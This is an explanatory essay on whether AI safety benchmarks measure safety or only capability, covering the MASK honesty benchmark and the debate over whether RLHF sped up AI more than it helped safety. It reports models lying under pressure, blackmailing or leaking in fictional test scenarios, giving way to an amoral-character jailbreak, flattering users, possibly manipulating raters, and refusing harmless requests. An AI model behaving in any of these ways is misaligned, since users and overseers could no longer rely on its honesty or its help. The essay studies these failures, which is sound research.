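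A reader made almost this point in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the authors' summary of their paper. The reader noted that the paper mentions slope in one figure but never defines it, and that a company can use a score that rises a lot with capability for safetywashing. One of the authors replied that they had focused on correlation to have a standard measure. He agreed that when scores barely vary between weak and strong models, a targeted method may stand out even if the correlation is high, and that the paper could have mentioned this.

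### Company safety training is already in the data

Another commenter on the same post pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply. A benchmark could therefore correlate with capability because companies worked on the problem rather than because scale solved it. If companies start removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP scores will begin to rise with capability. The commenter added that someone could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with safety training.

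The author accepted that the correlations aren't causal and might not hold for other models. He defended them as a practical starting point for finding which problems will persist with scale, and thought they made most sense among models with similar training or from the same family.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 leading models in 10 languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.47 across the 100 combinations. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average reduced the correlation to −0.03. So a model that was unusually good at, say, Spanish was no safer in Spanish than its overall record would suggest. The original correlation arose because some models and some languages did better on both measures, which could have many causes besides general ability.

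Comparing base models with chat models gives a rough idea of what company training does. In base models, jailbreak resistance falls as capability rises, with correlations between −61.5% and −79.2%. Base models aren't trained to refuse requests, so more capable ones are better at carrying out harmful ones. In chat models, these correlations are much weaker. The correlation for ambiguous BBQ moves in the opposite direction, from 30.8% in base models to −37.3% in chat models. These shifts are not due to scale, though the difference between the two groups was smaller and less consistent than expected.

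### Noise and the wrong benchmark

A low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. So would one that nearly every model passes, because the remaining differences are mostly luck. Ren and colleagues found this problem in MoralChoice, a test of moral judgment on which most models scored near 100%.

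Twenty-six models are also too few to give precise figures. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.40 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, by a standard approximation. They are not independent, since eight are Qwen models of different sizes. The difference between a benchmark at 35% and one at 45% therefore means little, but the gap between TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test is far too large to be noise.

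Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, first found a trade-off between safety benchmarks for AI agents, but it disappeared when they included more models. Among the first seven models, those that correctly identified harmless behavior in records of other agents' actions seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves. The correlation between the two benchmark scores was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18. In a quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was 0.5 or more in either direction.

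Wang and colleagues found a case similar to the Brier score in R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model records of agents' actions and asks whether they are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU is 0.71 when scored by balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when scored only by how often the model recognizes safe records as safe. R-Judge's official score has a worse problem, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models they tested.

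A safety benchmark can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a weak model that tries to commit fraud and gets stuck counts as safe. More capable models would then look less safe even if every model were equally willing to do harm.

Over-cautious models cause a similar problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three separate abilities to explain them, because a single one explained only 47% of the variation. One was strictness about refusing. Models that did well on it refused harmful requests but also harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off with other benchmarks. A developer can therefore improve a refusal score by making the model less helpful to everyone, without adding any capability, and the score can still have a low correlation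 with capabilities.

A benchmark's format can affect how closely its scores track capabilities. Desai and colleagues found that scoring format was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks would rank models similarly. Benchmarks in which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another, whatever they were supposed to measure. Shared format may have inflated some of the correlations in *Safetywashing*, where most of the capabilities benchmarks have fixed right answers, as do several of the safety benchmarks that correlate with them. TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities is 81.2% in multiple-choice form. When models write their own answers, it is 72.9% if an answer has to be both true and informative, but 32.8% if it only has to be true, since "I have no comment" then counts as a success.

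### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The models tested in *Safetywashing* are now old. The paper includes GPT-4o only in a side calculation of capabilities scores, because most of its method needs access that companies don't give. It also warns that correlations change. TruthfulQA scores were less closely tied to scale among weaker models, since somewhat larger models at first repeated more misconceptions. The paper considers it reasonable to expect the same reversal for sycophancy, with the largest models eventually flattering less.

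In the broadest later check, Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal did not fit this pattern. The results were similar when the team separately analyzed models released before and after October 2024. With different models and largely different tests, the study supports the main finding of *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks mostly measure something other than safety.

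Other recent benchmarks measure behavior instead of knowledge, and their scores usually correlate only weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity. Its safety score had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the highest-rated and the least safe models, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much safer. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about applying human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the benchmark's own capability measure but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

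Some safety problems may get worse as models become more capable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* lists several benchmarks with early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues, who measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, at first found that the more capable of 21 models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and good behavior was −0.44. After they added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16, and they couldn't establish whether the relationship had really changed.

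### The MASK benchmark

*Safetywashing* criticized TruthfulQA for rewarding models for being right, which makes more knowledgeable models look more honest. Several of the same researchers later built the kind of benchmark that paper had called for. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake.

Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A pressure prompt, written by a person, gives the model a reason to get the fact wrong, for example by asking for a press statement that would read better with a different figure. The researchers also ask the model about the fact in three neutral prompts, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief. A second language model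 identifies the answer given in each response, and a program compares the answers. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, the model has lied. A false belief alone counts as inaccuracy, not dishonesty.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Of the ten whose lying rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least, in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest by this measure (−59.9%).

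Part of the negative figure may come from the scoring, which can't count a case as a lie when the model has no consistent belief about the fact. Suppose a small model has a belief in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and both lie in 40% of the cases where they have one. The small model then lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, although they are equally dishonest. The automatic scoring is also imperfect, agreeing with human labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150. Another weakness is that the prompts build in the intent to mislead, and the benchmark doesn't test for it in each case. A model that writes a false press statement because a client asked for one may therefore be following instructions too willingly, which isn't quite the same as deceiving its user.

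None of this would make honesty rise with scale, and the differences between leading models are too big for the scoring to explain. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that honesty depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on what a model learns in pretraining. They also improved it with some simple methods, including one that directly adjusts the model's internal representations.

### Fixed by scale or fixed by companies

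A low capabilities correlation suggests that making models larger won't by itself solve a problem, but it doesn't show that the problem will go unsolved without safety researchers. For example, jailbreak resistance does not come with scale, but companies have strong reasons of their own to work on it. Delaney and colleagues made the same judgment about robustness in general.

AI companies seem to have made some progress against jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues tried a well-known one, in which the user asks the model to play an amoral character, 11 of 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 refused every request. No model had a perfect average across three such jailbreaks. In their first group of 21 models, resistance to these jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability (a correlation of 0.08). In a larger group of 41, it rose with capability (0.34), as it would if companies were putting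 more safety training into their better models. However, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also compared models from different companies and found that, after adjusting for capability, the company that made a model accounted for about a third of the remaining differences in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of those in jailbreak resistance. Each company contributed only a few models, but this result is hard to explain if safety depends mainly on scale. If a company's models are safer than equally capable models from its rivals, its own choices are probably part of the reason. Predicting whether those choices will spread still requires forecasting incentives.

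General capability may not come from scale alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind Epoch's index of 39 benchmarks. The first component had positive weights on all the benchmarks and explained about half of the variation. A much weaker second component separated models that were good at working as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

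Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that improve together because customers want them all and companies pay for work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

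In the contingent world, a high capabilities correlation would mean only that companies have been working on the safety property at the same time as everything else. The property would keep improving while they funded that work, and might stop if they moved the money elsewhere. The compute check doesn't settle this, because the companies that spend most on compute can also afford the most work on everything else. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

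Neither scale nor customer demand can be relied on to make models honest under pressure. Judging by the MASK results, larger models won't stop lying by default. Some customers, such as hospitals, need honest systems, but one who asks for a misleading press statement gets what they wanted when the model lies. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less than half as often as Grok 2, so at least one company had already done much better than a competitor, whether or not it was trying to improve honesty.

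## Would RLHF have been developed anyway?

Forecasts of what companies will do are hard to check, but for RLHF much of the evidence is now available. It went from a blog post to a mass-market product in seven years, and several of the people involved have described how. Paul Christiano and his main critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about whether it was bound to happen. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment.

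### From a blog post to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and already thought it was the simplest plausible way to align an AI system. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. He wanted to work on fixes such as amplification and adversarial training, but these also require learning from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on such judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

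Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 after a PhD in learning theory, and according to Filan (2021) he eventually ran its language model alignment team. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. He and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that June. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one, and a reward model learned from those choices. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

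Applying RLHF to language was harder. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who went on to create the first GPT, built a prototype using LSTMs, the neural networks that language models used before the transformer. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version by mid-2018 and a first amplification prototype by the end of that year, but he later said both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

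Geoffrey Irving, who also joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move to debate, and he was even more convinced that language was the right place to do it. In 2018 he started a larger team, which published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in September 2019. With 5,000 human comparisons, GPT-2 learned to continue a text in a requested style. With 60,000 comparisons it learned to summarize articles, but mostly by copying whole sentences, and the team suspected that its raters relied on simple rules of thumb.

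Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. His team's 2020 paper on summarizing, which Cotra thought nobody else would have matched for a year or so, advanced the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of the team, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, then applied it to OpenAI's products and produced InstructGPT. Others studied tasks where people need an AI system's help with part of the problem, which was closer to the original purpose. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

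ChatGPT came from a different group. In the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman told Dwarkesh Patel that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. The team had worked on WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web. People who ask questions want to ask follow-ups, so the next version had to hold a conversation. Schulman's account is mostly about usefulness. The chatbot role gave both the model and the people rating it a clearer definition of helpfulness than text completion did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Concern about future AI had driven the work on RLHF from 2015 to 2019, but by 2022 the wish for a better product would have been reason enough to develop it.

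### Christiano's case that it was coming

Christiano mainly argues that his team did RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. In 2018 there was little to gain from making GPT-style models more helpful, because the models were too weak to sell.

For ChatGPT in particular, Christiano pointed to Schulman, who worked mainly on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Schulman had also invented PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT's third step. Someone with that background and access to GPT-3 would need a source of reward, and people's opinions of the model's answers are an obvious one.

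Christiano thought that if the world had ended up without RLHF, it would have been because cruder methods worked just as well, not because nobody had tried. He also thought models might later predict human judgments well enough that companies would need no new ratings. These views reflected a general disagreement with Habryka. Christiano tends to attribute technological change to underlying conditions, and he thinks Habryka attributes more of it to chance.

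His own history counts somewhat against him. If most researchers in 2017 thought the approach impractical, a well-informed person could not have concluded from their views that it was inevitable. But they objected to the cost of human judgments, and that cost fell as models improved. Schulman recalled that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and that about 30 examples were enough to teach the model, fairly generally, what it couldn't do. Anyone who tried the approach on a 2022 model would have thought it cheap.

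### Habryka's reply

Habryka argued that other companies had had time to set up their own RLHF pipelines. In the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, the only other lab focused on capabilities to do so was Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The gap was about two and a half years, since OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. A year and a half is closer to the time between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The correction seems to help Habryka, because it gives competitors another year in which they failed to take a supposedly obvious step. The gap could even be counted from September 2019, when OpenAI published how it had trained GPT-2 on human preferences, which would make it more than three years.

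However, a company also needed a model worth training with RLHF. Competitors could rent access to GPT-3 but not retrain it freely, and it took them time to build models as large. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI's own models had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the basis for ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 finished training at the beginning of 2022, and counting from then, competitors were less than a year behind.

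Habryka was also unconvinced by the example of Schulman, who he said was himself motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's later career fits both descriptions. In 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment, and about six months later he left Anthropic and joined a new AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

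A better reason to doubt that Schulman's team is independent evidence is that it already had colleagues and methods from the alignment team when it came to build a chatbot. The notes to his interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, list WebGPT's 18 authors. Schulman is last, and the others include Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu, who are the first two authors on the InstructGPT paper and had also worked on the 2020 summarizing paper. WebGPT also learned from human feedback. Nobody can observe what Schulman's team would have done without those colleagues and methods.

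This argument depends partly on who we assume was absent. If only Christiano had never joined OpenAI, the delay might have been short, because Irving would still have wanted RLHF as a step toward debate and Amodei was already keen on human feedback. If nobody worried about advanced AI had worked there, the argument depends on Schulman or, if Habryka is right about him, on other companies. Christiano's claim is strongest when applied only to himself. It can't defend a whole community of researchers when the people who would have done the work anyway were also members.

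### The efficiency argument, applied to RLHF

Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano once doubted RLHF would have as big an effect as it later had in ChatGPT. As Habryka remembered it, Christiano reasoned that if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, more people focused on capabilities would already have been working on RLHF. ChatGPT's success refutes this reasoning only if RLHF was responsible for a large part of that success, and Christiano credited most of it to the chat format and easy access.

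The efficiency argument also fits poorly with the claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF soon, since competitors who had overlooked a valuable method might have kept overlooking it. Christiano can hold both views if RLHF had little value before GPT-3 and a lot afterward. That position is reasonable, and it implies that people with no connection to OpenAI's alignment team should have started moving toward RLHF between mid-2020 and late 2022.

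At least one outsider thought capabilities researchers needed encouragement. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site written soon after InstructGPT appeared, predicted that it would be a big deal and urged even "purely capabilities focused folks" to take an interest. The post also suggested borrowing a technique that the writer's former labmates had developed for a similar setup, so people outside OpenAI had also been trying such things.

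### People who got there without the safety motive

Training machines on human approval is older than OpenAI. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin published a method called TAMER, in which a person watched a program play Tetris and signaled approval or disapproval. In 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag in France described a system that learned from a person's preferences between two demonstrations. They had in mind robot swarms, for which even an expert can hardly write down a reward or demonstrate the right behavior. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and his colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as this French work, and that their main contribution was to make it work with deep neural networks on much more complex behavior.

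Language researchers also reached the idea for their own reasons. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler collected human ratings of 800 machine translations, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The translations improved by more than one point on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Their method had the same main parts as RLHF and came a year before OpenAI published its version with GPT-2. Kreutzer and others also tried feedback from eBay's customers. Star ratings were too unreliable to help, but signals from how people used a search tool improved the translations.

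Researchers also used human feedback to train chatbots and summarizers. A Montreal university team that entered Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2017 applied reinforcement learning to crowdsourced ratings and real conversations to teach its system which of several candidate replies to give. At MIT, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained dialogue models in 2019 on indirect signs of what people liked, such as the sentiment of users' replies. In the same month as the GPT-2 paper, a group that included researchers in Darmstadt published a summarizer trained on a reward model learned from human ratings of 2,500 summaries.

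Most of these systems were small, and each was built for a single task rather than to follow whatever instruction a customer typed. University groups couldn't have trained a general model on the scale of GPT-3. But these systems show that combining human ratings, a model that predicts them and reinforcement learning did not depend on worries about advanced AI.

### When other companies did it

Companies with large models are the better test of timing. The table lists when several of them published work on training a language model with human ratings.

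| Company | Published | What it did | Connection to OpenAI's alignment team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January 2022 | LaMDA, a chatbot that learned to predict people's ratings, then used the predictions to filter and rank its own replies, without reinforcement learning | No shared leaders, though OpenAI's papers were public |
| DeepMind | March 2022 | GopherCite, which used RLHF to answer questions with supporting quotations | Geoffrey Irving was an author, and DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper |
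| Anthropic | April 2022 | A general assistant trained with RLHF | Former OpenAI staff founded the company, including Amodei |
| Meta | August 2022 | BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot meant to improve from users' feedback, without RLHF | No shared leaders |
| DeepMind | September 2022 | Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF | Irving again |
| Meta | July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, trained with RLHF on more than a million comparisons | No shared leaders, but ChatGPT was already famous |

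Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI, because DeepMind had published two RLHF systems before ChatGPT came out. He later asked more specifically for RLHF teams at organizations not downstream of Christiano's involvement. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic meets that condition. None of the companies in the table without such a connection had published a large language model trained with full RLHF by November 2022.

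This is evidence for Habryka, but weaker than it looks. Companies don't publish all their work. Irving and the founders of Anthropic took their expertise to other companies, so it is hard to count any later team as independent. Once OpenAI had published the method, a competitor could wait and see whether it was worth copying. If nobody had published it, the same competitor might have worked it out from the research on translation and dialogue, or might not have tried for years.

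### Whether, when and in what form

Somebody would almost certainly have trained language models on human ratings. Several university groups already had, and by 2022 Google and Meta were doing it in their own ways. Christiano's claim that RLHF was going to happen sooner or later is well supported, and Habryka's objections are mostly about how much later it would have happened.

Any estimate of the delay is a guess. If OpenAI had had no alignment researchers but Schulman's team had still turned to language models in mid-2020, the team might have needed two to three years to produce something like InstructGPT, which would then have arrived between mid-2022 and mid-2023, about six to eighteen months late. Irving's team had needed a year or more to get its first results, and OpenAI took more than two further years to put the method into a product, but a team starting in 2020 would have had much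 better models. If Schulman had chosen other work, Google would have been a likely candidate to develop RLHF, and a delay of two years or more seems possible. Commercial pressure would have shortened the delay, but there would have been less of that pressure without InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

The substitute might not have been RLHF in the strict sense. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, available to developers before ChatGPT, seems to have learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, according to a commenter under Christiano's post who cited the company's model index. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model and came out a few days before ChatGPT. Some researchers call both methods RLHF, so two people can disagree about whether RLHF was inevitable while agreeing on what would have happened.

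Schulman thought that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. People would have had to edit the model's answers and retrain it on the edited versions several times, which he said looks a bit like reinforcement learning anyway. A single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough.

Christiano valued RLHF partly because later methods such as debate also need a learned substitute for an expensive human judge. Google built one into LaMDA by training it to predict human ratings and using those predictions to choose which reply a user saw. Companies would therefore probably have developed such substitutes at about the same time without an alignment team. They might have waited longer to train their models hard against these substitutes, which is the step that rewards a model for exploiting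 the judge's mistakes.

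## Did RLHF help safety more than capabilities?

Christiano's team made RLHF available sooner, even if another team would have developed it within a year or two. This may have helped safety research, the AI business, or both. Christiano thinks the work was good on balance, while Habryka and some other alignment researchers think it mostly made AI easier to sell.

### What an early start was supposed to allow

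Christiano argues that researchers need to put a basic solution into practice before they can work productively on harder problems. In 2017 nobody had trained a large language model on human judgments, so researchers couldn't check whether such a model would learn to deceive its judges. Few people wanted to fix a speculative flaw in an unused method when existing models had plenty of ordinary failures to work on.

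Trying the method can also show which problems need no work. In Christiano's view, a lot of older alignment research covered only part of what RLHF does, and much of it would matter only if RLHF needed too many human judgments to be practical. The simulated robot that learned backflips from about 900 human judgments was early evidence that RLHF didn't need too many.

RLHF also includes a model trained to stand in for an expensive judge. Debate needs such a model, and so does recursive reward modeling, in which people judge a hard task with help from AI systems they trained on easier tasks.

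The last benefit is practical experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that engineers can build complicated things in small steps, and that some of the plans Yudkowsky dismisses are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He warns that if the field deliberately avoids any problem whose solution would make AI more useful, it might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to put its ideas into practice when it had to.

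All of these benefits depend on later research, so RLHF's value for safety depends on how useful that research was. Christiano thinks each project to improve RLHF needs its own argument that it fixes an important failure before it counts as alignment progress.

### The charges against RLHF

The most common objection is that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Christiano replies that RLHF had little effect on companies' revenue when he worked on it, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thinks it is unwise to slow AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones.

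His other reply is the overhang argument. If nobody makes models useful, people underestimate what the models can do and spend less on them. Once people notice, spending rises quickly from a low base, and progress is more abrupt. Christiano would therefore prefer that training the first transformative AI cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion. For example, if nobody could spend more than $100 billion on a training run, companies already spending $10 billion could grow their runs only tenfold, while companies spending $1 billion could grow them a hundredfold. Christiano would rather have the extra time later, when dangerous AI is close, while someone who shares Soares's view of serial research would rather have it now.

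These two replies partly conflict. If imitation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, then leaving RLHF out would have hidden little of what models could do, so the overhang would have been small.

Critics also say that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad but leaves bad behavior that looks good. Christiano points out that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also use it to study the problem, by training a model on the ratings of easily fooled judges and having better judges check the results. He adds that without RLHF, companies would use cruder patches that hide the same symptoms. This is a good answer for researchers who look for hidden failures, but it is less reassuring about a company that stops looking once complaints stop, though Christiano doubts that such a company would have looked for a deeper fix anyway.

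A third group thinks RLHF is less safe than imitation. One commenter argued that a model that only predicts human text mostly does what people would plausibly do, whereas training it to get high ratings changes it in ways nobody understands. Christiano answered that most of these changes also appear after supervised fine-tuning, but he accepted that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to get high ratings by whatever means work, including manipulating the rater. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reviews the evidence on sycophancy, a milder version of this. It reports that pretrained models already flatter their users and that RLHF can make this worse, but the evidence it reviews doesn't show how much of the flattery RLHF causes.

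The final objection is that training on human judgments can't work for very powerful AI, and that progress on RLHF distracts the field from this problem. Christiano agrees that this would be a strong argument if true, because most of the benefits he lists would not be real. But he thinks almost all the reasons for expecting failure apply only above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He also thinks the existing arguments make it plausible that models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions, but don't justify putting the probability at 90% instead of 50%. People who put it at 90% will see little value in RLHF, regardless of its effect on products.

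### Estimating the harm

Habryka eventually explained how he arrived at $10 billion of extra investment from ChatGPT.

1. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to startups and other new organizations, and the rest was spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
2. He thought investment could vary by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion.
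3. He attributed about half of that variation to whether particular products succeed, which gives $50–125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would then have to account for 8–20% of the product-related variation to be worth $10 billion.

He thought this was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so on his figures RLHF was responsible for at least $5 billion.

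Christiano had objected that so many other things affected investment, including Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI, that effects as large as the one Habryka claimed would add up to far more than the total. He later pointed out that this was flawed because independent causes combine by adding their variances, not their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he could probably accept $10 billion, which is 2–5% of the total.

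Another commenter thought the total was too high. If four large companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 employees at $300,000 a year. The commenter guessed that the four companies together spent closer to $50 billion. That would reduce Habryka's total to about $150 billion and the product-related part to about $37.5 billion, so ChatGPT would have to account for 27% of the product-related part.

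The larger disagreement was over how much the added investment sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as effective as most AI spending because it was aimed more directly at AGI, which would raise Christiano's one or two weeks to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's final estimate was higher because he also expected the new investment to attract more, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race between companies.

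| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion | Probably accepts this as 2–5% of a broad total |
| How much more that money speeds up AGI than average AI spending | 3–5 times | Gives no separate figure |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small, since supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect |
| AGI arrives earlier because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

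Every number in the table is a guess, and neither of them had data on how investment turns into time. The multiplier matters most for the gap between their totals, but the third row matters more for judging RLHF. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's effect, it brought AGI forward by 4–8 weeks on Habryka's figures. If supervised training would have done as well, RLHF hardly changed the timing, however large ChatGPT's effect was.

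Christiano also doubted that the $10 billion was extra money. He thought ChatGPT caused a stir because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

He separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

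Habryka was more worried about how many companies had joined the race than about the weeks. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AI labs, and he expected their involvement to make regulation harder. A commenter thought regulation might instead become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals and because sudden advances could frighten the public into supporting it.

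### What RLHF added to imitation

The evidence on whether supervised fine-tuning would have been enough comes mostly from 2022 and 2023. If RLHF added little beyond supervised fine-tuning, it did little harm through commercialization, but it also did little to make the models of the time safer.

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3, but InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so this comparison doesn't show how much RLHF contributed on its own. Ouyang and colleagues compared each stage for the full-sized models. Plain GPT-3 did worst, a prompt with well-chosen examples helped, supervised fine-tuning helped more, and RLHF did best. RLHF used far more computation than supervised fine-tuning. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives 60 petaflop/s-days for RLHF, 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning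 and 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, but leaves out the cost of collecting human ratings.

The extra training did not improve every measure of safety. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Among the full-sized models, the supervised one was the least toxic, but contractors liked its answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was giving very short or broken replies.

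OpenAI's next pair of models, text-davinci-002 without full RLHF and text-davinci-003 with it, offers a closer comparison. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* tested both on sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, 002 was right 91.6% of the time and 003 only 87.2%. Without examples, 003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than 002's, and about as good as 002's with examples. Scale supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for 003, so it had a reason to present the new model well. OpenAI may also have changed the training data along with the method. Still, the results suggest that, as with InstructGPT, RLHF mostly gave ordinary users what a skilled user could already get with a better prompt.

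OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it, and attributes the model's exam ability mainly to pretraining. It also reports that post-training made GPT-4 more factual and better behaved. Together, these results look like differential progress by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, which is improving safety at a fixed level of general capability. But Habryka was concerned about the investment that a more pleasant model attracts, which exam scores don't measure.

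In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot by imitation alone, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003 and 43% of the time against GPT-4. The models had different pretraining, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF, but they do support Christiano's view that a company without RLHF could have built an appealing chatbot from good examples. However, LIMA gave safe answers to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, and did worst when the intent was implicit. This may be due more to its training data, which had only 13 safety examples, than to the limits of imitation.

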